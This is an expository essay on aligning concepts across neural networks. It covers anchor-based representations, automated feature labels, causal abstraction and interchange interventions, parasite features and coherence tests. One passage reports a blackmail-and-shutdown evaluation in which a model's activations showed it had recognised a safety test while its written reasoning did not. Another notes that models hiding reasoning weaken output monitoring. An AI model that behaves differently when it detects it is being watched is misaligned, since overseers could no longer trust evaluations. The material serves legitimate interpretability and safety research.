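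Matching curved concepts requires a function from one shape to the other, and finding it can require pairs of points already known to correspond. A perfect circle, for example, looks the same after any rotation or reflection. If two models each represent time of day as a circle, and we know only that noon in one corresponds to noon in the other, two functions still fit, and one of them reverses the order of the hours. A second known pair, such as three o'clock, would rule out one of the functions, but midnight would not, because both functions send midnight to midnight.

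## What can stand in for readable labels

People who build an ontology name a class "Diamond" to tell others what belongs in it. A learned feature, such as a direction in a network's activations, comes without a name. Shared examples can partly replace names, since they can show that two features correspond even if nobody can name either. But people also need words for the features to interpret them or state goals in terms of them, and researchers now use language models to write these descriptions.

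### Teaching a concept by example

In *Learning to Share Meaning in a Multi-Agent System*, Williams (2004) built programs that teach each other concepts by exchanging web pages. Each program starts from one user's bookmarks and treats the folders as classes. Suppose program A has a folder called "Newspapers" and sends program B the addresses of ten pages from it. B sorts these pages using the rules it has learned for its own folders. If nine go into "Web News", that folder scores 0.9. B compares the score with a threshold, which depends on how well its rules for that folder worked on the pages it learned from. It then replies that it knows the concept, may know it, or does not. If it knows or may know the concept, it also sends back some of its own pages so that A can run the same check.

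The folder names do not have to match, but good scores do not guarantee that B has learned the intended concept. One learned rule put a page under pet dogs if it contained the word "because" but not "danny". This presumably worked on the training pages by accident.

*Handling interoperability by learning ontology mappings* (Roos and Wiesman, 2006) matches the fields of two databases without using the field names. It first looks for records that share enough words to be about the same person, and then for rules that turn one record into the other. For example, one database lists Archibald Haddock's "street" as "Castle Lane 1", while the other has "Castle Lane" in "pas" and "1" in "pan", so the rule joins "pas" and "pan" to get "street". The method still relies on readable text inside the fields.

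Both methods need items that both sides can identify. Williams assumes that every program can identify every page and perceives it without error. Such items are easy to provide for two networks that take the same kind of input, since both can process the same sentences.

### Two anchors and a rotated space

Networks that learn the same task from different random starting values often end up with spaces that differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, used this to compare networks without fitting any map. They choose some inputs a₁, …, aₙ as anchors and replace the activation e(x) for an input x with a list of its similarities to the anchors' activations:

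r(x) = (sim(e(x), e(a₁)), …, sim(e(x), e(aₙ)))

They use the cosine as the similarity, because rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space leaves it unchanged. Here is an example with two anchors in a plane:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Input x | Cosines of x with the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Model B (A rotated by 90 degrees and doubled) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0.8, 0.6 |
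| Model C (A stretched threefold in one direction) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0.8, 1.8) | 0.41, 0.91 |

The activations for x in models A and B have identical lists of similarities to the anchors, even though they are at right angles and would look unrelated if compared directly. Both anchors are necessary, because an activation at (0.8, −0.6) in model A also has a cosine of 0.8 with anchor 1 and differs from x only in its cosine with anchor 2. A space with d dimensions requires d anchors in independent directions, and more if the activations are noisy.

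The same anchors can also determine a linear map. The only linear map that sends A's anchors to B's is (u, v) ↦ (−2v, 2u), and it correctly sends (0.8, 0.6) to (−1.2, 1.6).

Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of English word vectors, with 300 random words as anchors. For each of about 20,000 words, they ranked the vectors in one collection by similarity to the word's vector in the other. They averaged the reciprocal of the correct word's rank, which gives 1 if the correct word always comes first. The average was zero for the original vectors and 0.94 to 0.98 for the lists of similarities to the anchors. The words' neighbourhoods agreed less well, with about five of the ten nearest neighbours in common. The test still uses labels, but they are on the inputs instead of the features. The researchers could pair the anchors only because both collections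 contain the same English words.

Model C shows where the method breaks down. Stretching the space changes the cosines, and the activations of transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are often stretched like this. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, therefore use a different similarity:

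s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here x and a are activations, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how far the activations spread in each direction. If model A's activations average zero and have a variance of 1 in every direction, model C's have a variance of 9 in the stretched direction. The similarity of x to anchor 2 in model C is then 1.8 × 3 / 9 = 0.6, as in model A. All three models now give 0.8 and 0.6. Svendsen and colleagues adjust the covariance slightly to keep the calculation stable, so the correction is not exact.

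They also replaced the random anchors with learned ones, each a weighted average of many inputs, with the same weights in every model. They tested both changes on GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma by looking up each test sentence in another model. The correct sentence came first between 0.4% and 10% of the time with random anchors and cosines, and between 88% and 96% of the time with both changes. In their image tests, the new similarity often did worse than the cosine when the anchors were random, so it seems to need good anchors.

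### How many pairs it takes

Svendsen and colleagues used 300 anchors to classify images, but they needed many more pairs than that, because each anchor is an average over many paired inputs. Accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, or 5 to 15 for each dimension of the space. Pairs are easy to get when both models take text or both take images, but when one takes images and the other takes text, someone has to know which caption belongs to which picture.

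In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) studied how much can be learned from a small number of such pairs. Their method fits a linear map to the known pairs, then uses it as a rough guide for learning from a million unpaired pictures and a million unpaired texts. It failed with 100 pairs. With 10,000, it ranked the correct caption first for 34% of pictures, compared with 27% for a standard method that used only the pairs. The standard method reached 46% with a million pairs. With only 1,000 pairs of speech and text, plus unpaired data, SOTAlign ranked the correct text first for 78% of recordings. The two tests searched different collections, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap makes sense because a transcript contains every spoken word, while a caption leaves out most of the picture.

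A few pairs can also stabilise a method that mostly works without them. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) pooled several image models that had processed the same images and several text models that had processed the same texts, then matched the two pools by their structure. The error is the average share of texts ranked above the correct one, so random guessing gives 50%.

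| Data | No known pairs | All pairs known |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and captions | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| English and Chinese talks | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Radiology images and captions | 51% | 15% |
| Molecules and descriptions | 52% | 5.6% |

For the photographs, ten known pairs cut the error from 1.0% to 0.6% and almost removed the variation between runs. For the radiology and molecule data, the method did no better than chance without pairs, and the wrong maps scored higher on its own measure of success than the maps that came from true pairs. A longer search would therefore not have helped, even though the good results with all pairs show that usable maps existed.

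People can pair activations from world models with different sensors by recording both models in the same situation at the same time. For example, they could put the robot with the infrared camera and the robot with the ordinary camera in front of the same hotplate. But this covers only situations that people can arrange, so they could not use the pairs to tell a real cat from a hacked camera unless somebody staged a hack.

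### Labels written by a language model

Pairs may show that feature 12 of one network corresponds to feature 40 of another, but not what either feature means. To find out, researchers usually run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature is most active. A language model writes a short description of the feature from these passages, often with the words on which it is most active marked. To score the description, researchers have a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, then measure how well the predictions match the recorded activity.

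The choice of new passages matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that, on closer inspection, might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God. This is a commentator's summary and gives no error rates, but the mistake is plausible.

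Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 1,000 new passages, and ten of those 50 are about God. If it is strongest on those ten, a language model that sees only the top examples will write "God". That label correctly predicts activity on the ten passages but misses the other 40. The broader label "religion" might fit 100 passages, including 45 of the 50, so it would miss only five but wrongly predict activity on 55. Both labels would score perfectly on a test that uses only the top examples. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because the useless label "never active" would be correct for 95% of the passages.

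A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly describes only when the feature is active, and features that are active together can have different effects. To test whether a label describes what a feature does, a researcher has to strengthen or remove the feature and see what changes.

Some researchers think the problem is the features rather than the labels. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the ordinary neurons of modern networks are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons) had one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but notes that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. If Cammarata is right, short labels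 should describe neurons better than most researchers would have expected. But he adds that neurons often have smaller jobs related to the main one, which a short label is likely to miss.

### Carrying labels to a new model

Labelling every feature of every new model takes a lot of work. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) avoid this by combining shared examples with generated labels. Their "atlas" is a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, with a description of each entry. They run Gemma and a new model on the same 500,000 passages, record how strongly each atlas entry and each neuron of the new model responds to each passage, and fit a map between the two. The map that worked best allows only rotations and reflections. To find where a Llama model represents chess, they use the map to translate the atlas entry for chess terminology into Llama's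 space, then look for the neurons that match it best. The top matches were active on passages about chess moves and chess software.

They tested the translation on 100 random atlas entries and ten layers from several models, checking whether each translated direction ranked the passages that activate the entry above those that do not. Given one passage of each type, the direction ranked them correctly 81% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The top of the ranking was less reliable. Average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, far above the 0.046 expected from random ranking. It measures what share of the passages ranked at or above each activating passage also activate the entry, so typically more than half of them did not.

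In a second test, the researchers took neurons from one Llama layer, generated texts from each neuron's description, and checked whether the atlas led back to the same neuron. The average reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. However, they included only the 454 neurons that passed a reliability filter. Their score for random guessing, 0.015, is what one would expect from ranking only those 454 neurons, rather than all 14,336 in the layer. The test therefore shows that the atlas works well for clear concepts with good descriptions, but provides little evidence about the rest.

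The translated directions can also steer a model. Puri and colleagues added them to the new model's activations as it wrote, and another language model judged whether the text was about the intended concept. At the best strength for each concept, steering at a single layer closed 24% to 55% of the gap between the usual share of on-topic texts and 100%. Steering at five layers of Llama at once closed 85%. These results are better evidence of what the directions do than how similar their top examples are.

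Puri and colleagues describe the atlas as human-labelled, but in these experiments automated methods wrote the labels. If the label for a Gemma entry is too narrow, every model that receives the label will have the same error. Comparing the models would not reveal the error, because their labels all come from the same source.

### Turning activations into text

Other tools describe a single activation without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards them when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

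This objective does not directly require the description to be true. If the verbaliser swapped "diamond" and "pedestal" throughout, as in Putnam's shuffle, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good. Such a swap is probably unlikely, because both copies start from a model that already uses the words in their ordinary senses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they could reveal details that one could infer from the context, such as a user's occupation. The team also used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and checked the findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

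In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The model refused to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. However, the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test more than 5% of the time, while in most of them its written reasoning almost never indicated this. The tool is most useful when the written output gives no sign of what the model has recognised, but its descriptions are also hardest to check in those cases.

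Activation oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. They resemble the reporter in the vault example, so training them on people's answers would leave the same doubt about what they had learned to report.

The Jacobian lens is simpler and gives words instead of sentences. It estimates how a small change in an activation at a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the resulting linear map to read out the words that the activation favours. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer, although the answer is "Austin". Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group similar activations, fit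 a separate map to each group, and combine the maps with learned weights that mostly discard the bad maps. Their version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better, but its output still needs filtering to remove spurious words.

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards tools that can help with safety soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. The team finds it tractable to translate activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

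### What a label is evidence of

A class name is evidence of what its author decided the class was for. If someone files a piece of glass under "Diamond", we conclude that the record is wrong and reclassify the glass. Class names can also mislead, because an author may choose a vague word or two authors may use the same word differently.

A generated label is a hypothesis about what a feature represents. If a feature labeled "diamond" is active on glass, this is evidence against the label rather than an error in the feature, because nobody decided that the feature should stand for diamonds.

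When two ontologies both contain a class called "Diamond", two groups of people independently chose that word, so a lexical matcher can reasonably treat the shared name as a clue that the classes match. A shared label is weaker evidence for two learned features, because the same language model may have written both labels after seeing similar top-activating examples, and it may have made the same mistake twice. A better test is to check whether the two features respond in the same way to inputs such as glass, cubic zirconia and pictures of diamonds, on which rival labels disagree.

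## What can stand in for axioms and entailment checks

A reasoner could reject the bad alignment in the diamond example because somebody had written down that no gem is a tool. A network's weights contain no such axiom, so a bad match between two networks doesn't produce a logical contradiction. Researchers therefore have to look for conflicts in the networks' predictions, in the effects of changing their internal states, or in the choices that agents make.

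### Agreement in prediction

The easiest check is to run two models on the same inputs and compare their outputs, but two models can agree on every input and still work differently inside. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on a task that psychologists use with children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither.

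Circuit 1 has two inner variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the circuit outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Circuit 2 also has two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and then outputs.

| First pair | Second pair | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | Answer of both circuits |
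|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Matches | Differs | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
| Differs | Matches | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| Differs | Differs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |

Comparing answers cannot distinguish the circuits. An extensional matcher, which compares when two items are active, would also pair B₁ with D₁, because they have the same value on every input. But B₁ helps determine the answer in circuit 1, and nothing in circuit 2 depends on D₁.

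### The interchange test

To detect this difference, one has to change an inner variable and watch the answer. The theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out in general form, makes this precise. It treats both a network and an algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables, and the simplest intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. Let τ be a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and let ω be a map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

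τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Christiano's requirement that translation commute with changes has the same form.

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention. One runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs it on the base again with part of its internal state set to the value it had on the source. One does the same with the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

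Suppose in the base the first pair matches and the second differs, so both circuits answer "no". In the source, the first pair differs. Copying B₁ from the source into circuit 1 gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, so the answer becomes "yes". Copying D₁ into circuit 2 changes nothing, and the answer stays "no". The test therefore rejects the pairing of B₁ with D₁, although they agree on every input.

Geiger and colleagues also wire up a small network that passes. Let the objects be numbers x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Four neurons compute

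h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Then u = h₁ + h₂ is 1 if the first pair differs, and v = h₃ + h₄ is 1 if the second does. The output is

y = ReLU(|u − v| − 0.99(u + v)),

and y = 0 means "yes". (The minus sign before 0.99 is missing from the printed weights, but the network needs it to give the right answers.) Take the base (1, 1, 1, 0), where u = 0, v = 1 and y = 0.01, so the answer is "no". In the source (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two neurons have the values 1 and 0. Copying these two values into the base makes u = 1, so |u − v| is 0, y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes", as circuit 1 predicts. The first two neurons together correspond to B₁.

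Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons. When Geiger and other researchers tested a network that had learned this task, they found no set of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They did find a match after rotating the layer's activation space. In this version of the test, they rotate the source and base activations, copy a few of the new coordinates from source to base, and rotate the result back. Gradient descent can search for a rotation that makes the network's output agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of these interventions in which the two outputs are the same.

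A second network can replace the algorithm. If feature 12 of one network corresponds to feature 40 of another, copying each feature's value from the same source input should change the two outputs in the same way. This test would catch pairs of features that are active together but have different effects.

### When any map is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit us to rotations, and networks may store some variables in more complicated ways. But the two circuits show what goes wrong without that limit.

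One can recover B₁ and B₂ from D₁ and D₂, because B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. One can therefore translate (D₁, D₂) into (B₁, B₂), replace B₁, and translate back by setting D₁ to B₁ and setting D₂ to 1 if B₁ = B₂ and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, the base has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translates to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Replacing B₁ with 0 and translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so circuit 2 now outputs "yes". Circuit 2 passes this test and every other interchange test for circuit 1, even though it never compares two inner variables to get its answer. It passes because the map compares B₁ with B₂ each time it translates back.

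Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if five conditions hold, then for any algorithm and any network there is an invertible map under which the algorithm passes every interchange test.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
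4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can identify the input exactly because each input has its own hidden state. A swap that changes the algorithm's variable produces a mixture of coordinates that no single input produces. The map can send each such mixture to an unused hidden state that yields the output the algorithm predicts, and Condition 3 guarantees that such a state exists. As in Putnam's argument, someone who already knows which results must be true can construct an interpretation that makes them true.

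Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using a type of neural network that can run backwards. On the task with two pairs, rotations matched circuit 1 well in the early layers of a small trained network, but much less well in the third. The flexible map scored close to 100% in all three layers. It also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. For an algorithm that copies the first object into an inner variable, even the flexible map stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small.

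The second task tested Pythia language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also included networks that did not. The flexible map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

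A score of 100% on an untrained network can't be evidence that the network uses the algorithm. However, the flexible maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that weren't in the maps' training data.

### What limiting the map achieves

If the map has to be linear, circuit 2 fails again, and it is easy to see why. Write the values of D₁ and D₂ as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and let the circuit answer "yes" whenever D₂ is above zero. Under a linear map, a swap adds a vector to the base state, and this vector depends only on the difference between source and base. Consider two swaps that should both set B₁ to "differs":

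| Base (D₁, D₂) | Source (D₁, D₂) | Source minus base | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | From yes to no |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | From no to yes |

The difference is the same in both rows, so any linear map adds the same vector in both. But D₂ must fall by at least 1 in the first row and rise by more than 1 in the second, so no linear map can work for both. A linear map cannot set the output for each combination of base and source separately, so when it succeeds, the success depends on how the network has arranged its states.

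Limiting the maps to linear ones needs a separate justification. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because a success with a non-linear map would establish less. There is also some evidence that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list supporting work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, and in 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although some of its features have more than one dimension. Linearly stored information is also easy for the next layer to use, because that layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. Small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols are a counterexample to linear storage, because they store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which no linear map can separate.

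A test that assumes linear storage cannot confirm that storage is linear. If a linear map fails, the variable may be absent, or the network may store it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear view because linear maps' scores rose with the 410-million-parameter model's performance during training, whereas flexible maps scored well throughout. But they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

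Geiger and colleagues propose a better justification. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can find in it, because the map gives its user control over the network. But most of these maps explain little, because people want to know what a network will do on inputs they have not tried. A map should keep working on new inputs if it uses parts of the state that the network uses. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on new versions of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. On this view, linearity is a rule of thumb, and the test of a map is whether it works on kinds of input that nobody used to fit it.

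### Parasite features

Linear maps are not reliable either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular. The model also represents whether the subject is a man or a woman, but this does not affect the verb it chooses.

Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be −1 when the model will choose a singular verb and +1 when it will choose a plural one. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). The invertible linear map z₁ = g + n, z₂ = g turns these states into (−2, −1) and (0, 1). Copying z₁ from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, −1). In the original coordinates, this is g = z₂ = −1 and n = z₁ − z₂ = 1, so the model now continues "the man" with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

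Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has two such directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation is enough.

They produced the false link between gender and number in Pythia 1B, which does no harm because no researcher would believe it. The carried 1 in addition is a more plausible feature. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might record whether the units add up to more than 9. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did. Deleting those two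 dimensions from the model's state lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. The model apparently depends very little on the variable that the test found, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

A second sign was that, in the two parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that steered the output. For a genuine feature, the link between a singular subject and a singular verb, the two directions could be aligned. So a match that passes the interchange test still needs at least a deletion test and a check of the angle between these directions.

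### Recovering a world model from choices

Behavioural queries rely on an agent's actions and don't require inspecting its internal states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out what an agent must have learned about its environment by giving it different goals and observing which actions it picks.

The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, every state can be reached from every other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent accepts goals that are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

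The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. One could ask the agent either to make the door open at most k times in ten pushes or to make it open more than k times, with a different first action for each option. An ideal agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The point at which it switches reveals that the probability is around 0.7. In general, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

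|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error with 101 steps can be almost five times P, so the agent might have learned nothing about an event such as somebody hacking a camera. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities.

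In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the assumption by failing completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that do not see the whole state. Because no agent is equally good at everything, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition.

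The recovered probabilities leave out some causal relations. Suppose at each step a door is open half the time, an alarm rings half the time, and the two agree 90% of the time. The door may set off the alarm, or the alarm may release the door. Both explanations give the same table of transition probabilities, and an agent can plan perfectly with the table alone. Their predictions differ only if someone disconnects the alarm. The door will still be open half the time if it sets off the alarm, but only 10% of the time if the alarm releases it. Unless disconnecting the alarm is one of the agent's actions, we cannot tell from its choices which explanation it believes, or whether it believes either.

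These error bounds can rule out some matches. Suppose two agents act in the same environment, and a proposed match pairs a transition of one with a transition of the other. If the two recovered probabilities differ by more than the sum of their error bounds, the match must be wrong. This test is the closest equivalent here to proving a contradiction. But it requires a guarantee that both agents are competent at the goals used, and in practice people can only estimate competence from samples. It also requires the states and actions to have names already, because the goals refer to them.

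### Whether networks have anything like axioms

Nobody writes axioms into a network, but its predictions might still follow rules. For example, if two routes through a city end at the same intersection, any continuation possible after one is possible after the other. This rule works much like an axiom because one can check its consequences without knowing how the network stores its map.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into two tests. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model finds the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

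"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows why checking the next step is not enough, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the models usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets that crossed over others, and the models produced far fewer valid routes when the researchers forced detours.

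Later work shows that how often a model breaks the rules can depend heavily on which moves its opponent plays. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, call a chess model sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 models and tested each against an adversarial program that chose legal moves likely to lead to an illegal reply. None of the models was sound. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, and in 97% of games against the adversarial program. A trained linear readout could extract the board from a model's activations, but in most models the extracted board state had no causal role in choosing the next move. Matching two chess networks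 by such readouts could therefore pair information that neither network uses to choose its moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined what a model does when it learns a new task from little data. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance. The transformer's answers implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not include distance at all. A model given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time. Poor results after further training don't prove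 that the original network lacked the relevant information, since training can fail to use it, but they are hard to reconcile with the network containing a single general law.

When the researchers trained an Othello model further to output the board, many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the right legal moves. The model seems to have merged positions that it didn't need to distinguish to predict legal moves, and other such models may do the same. Two models that merged the same positions could match each other well, although neither had the whole board.

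These networks are small and know only one domain. Frontier language models do better on tests of logic, but not perfectly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, asked the same logical question in different forms, in 350 groups. GPT-5.4 was consistent within 86.6% of the groups overall, but only 50% when the questions contained nested negations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability,

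P(A) = P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not B)P(not B).

If a model puts the chance of rain at 50%, and the chance of a delay at 80% with rain and 20% without, it should put the overall chance of a delay at 50%. Two of the seven models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it will not, a bettor can sell it a bet on each outcome for $1.10 in total, pay out one dollar on whichever wins, and keep ten cents. Forecasts about stock returns were substantially incoherent, more so when the events had richer logical relations, and irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

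Networks follow rules in the sense that their answers are usually consistent with one another. But the researchers supplied the rules in these tests, and they knew the street map, the rules of chess or the laws of probability. Where nobody knows a domain's rules, there is no obvious list of consequences to check.

### Samples instead of proofs

A reasoner's result about the diamonds holds for every possible industrial diamond and takes only a few steps to reach, while checks on networks cover only the cases someone tried. If 300 randomly chosen swaps all give the predicted result, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% failure rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) develops statistical certificates for sampled interventions, but such a certificate applies only to swaps drawn in the same way. The chess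 models show how much the failure rate can change when cases are chosen to cause failures.

An average can also fail to show where the failures are. If a match is wrong for 5% of inputs, and every swap that involves one of them fails, the interchange accuracy is still about 90%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs within which every swap works. Knowing which inputs the match holds for is more useful than knowing only its overall accuracy, and restricting the match to those inputs resembles adding a condition to a correspondence.

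A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as the claim that a chess model is sound. But trained networks almost never satisfy universal claims, so rejecting a match over one counterexample would rule out nearly every match, including good ones. Strictness makes sense in classical logic because an inconsistent set of axioms entails every sentence, which makes it useless until someone repairs it. But a network that gives incoherent probabilities for share prices may still answer chemistry questions well.

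A match should therefore be judged by whether it adds inconsistency. Symbolic matching already does this, because an alignment counts as incoherent only if it makes a class unsatisfiable that was satisfiable before the merger. With networks, one could use the match to identify B in both models, then combine the first model's P(B) with the second model's probabilities of A given B and given not-B, and compare the result with the second model's own P(A). If each model alone violates the law of total probability by 2 percentage points, a gap of 3 points is weak evidence against the match, while a gap of 30 would be a reason to suspect it. Even a large gap would not show that the match is wrong, because B may represent the same thing in both models while they assign it different probabilities.

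## Whether a goal survives translation between learned models

A match with a small error rate can be good enough for merging data but dangerous for translating a goal. Suppose a match misdescribes one situation in a thousand. Someone who looks up situations at random gets a wrong answer 0.1% of the time. An agent with a goal, however, compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest score, which may score highest because the match describes it wrongly. If one plan in a thousand contains a mistake that makes it look better than any real success, an agent that compares 10,000 plans will choose a mistaken one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

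A translated goal also has to cover every state of the new model, even those that nobody had in mind when stating the goal.

### A diamond maximiser learns new physics

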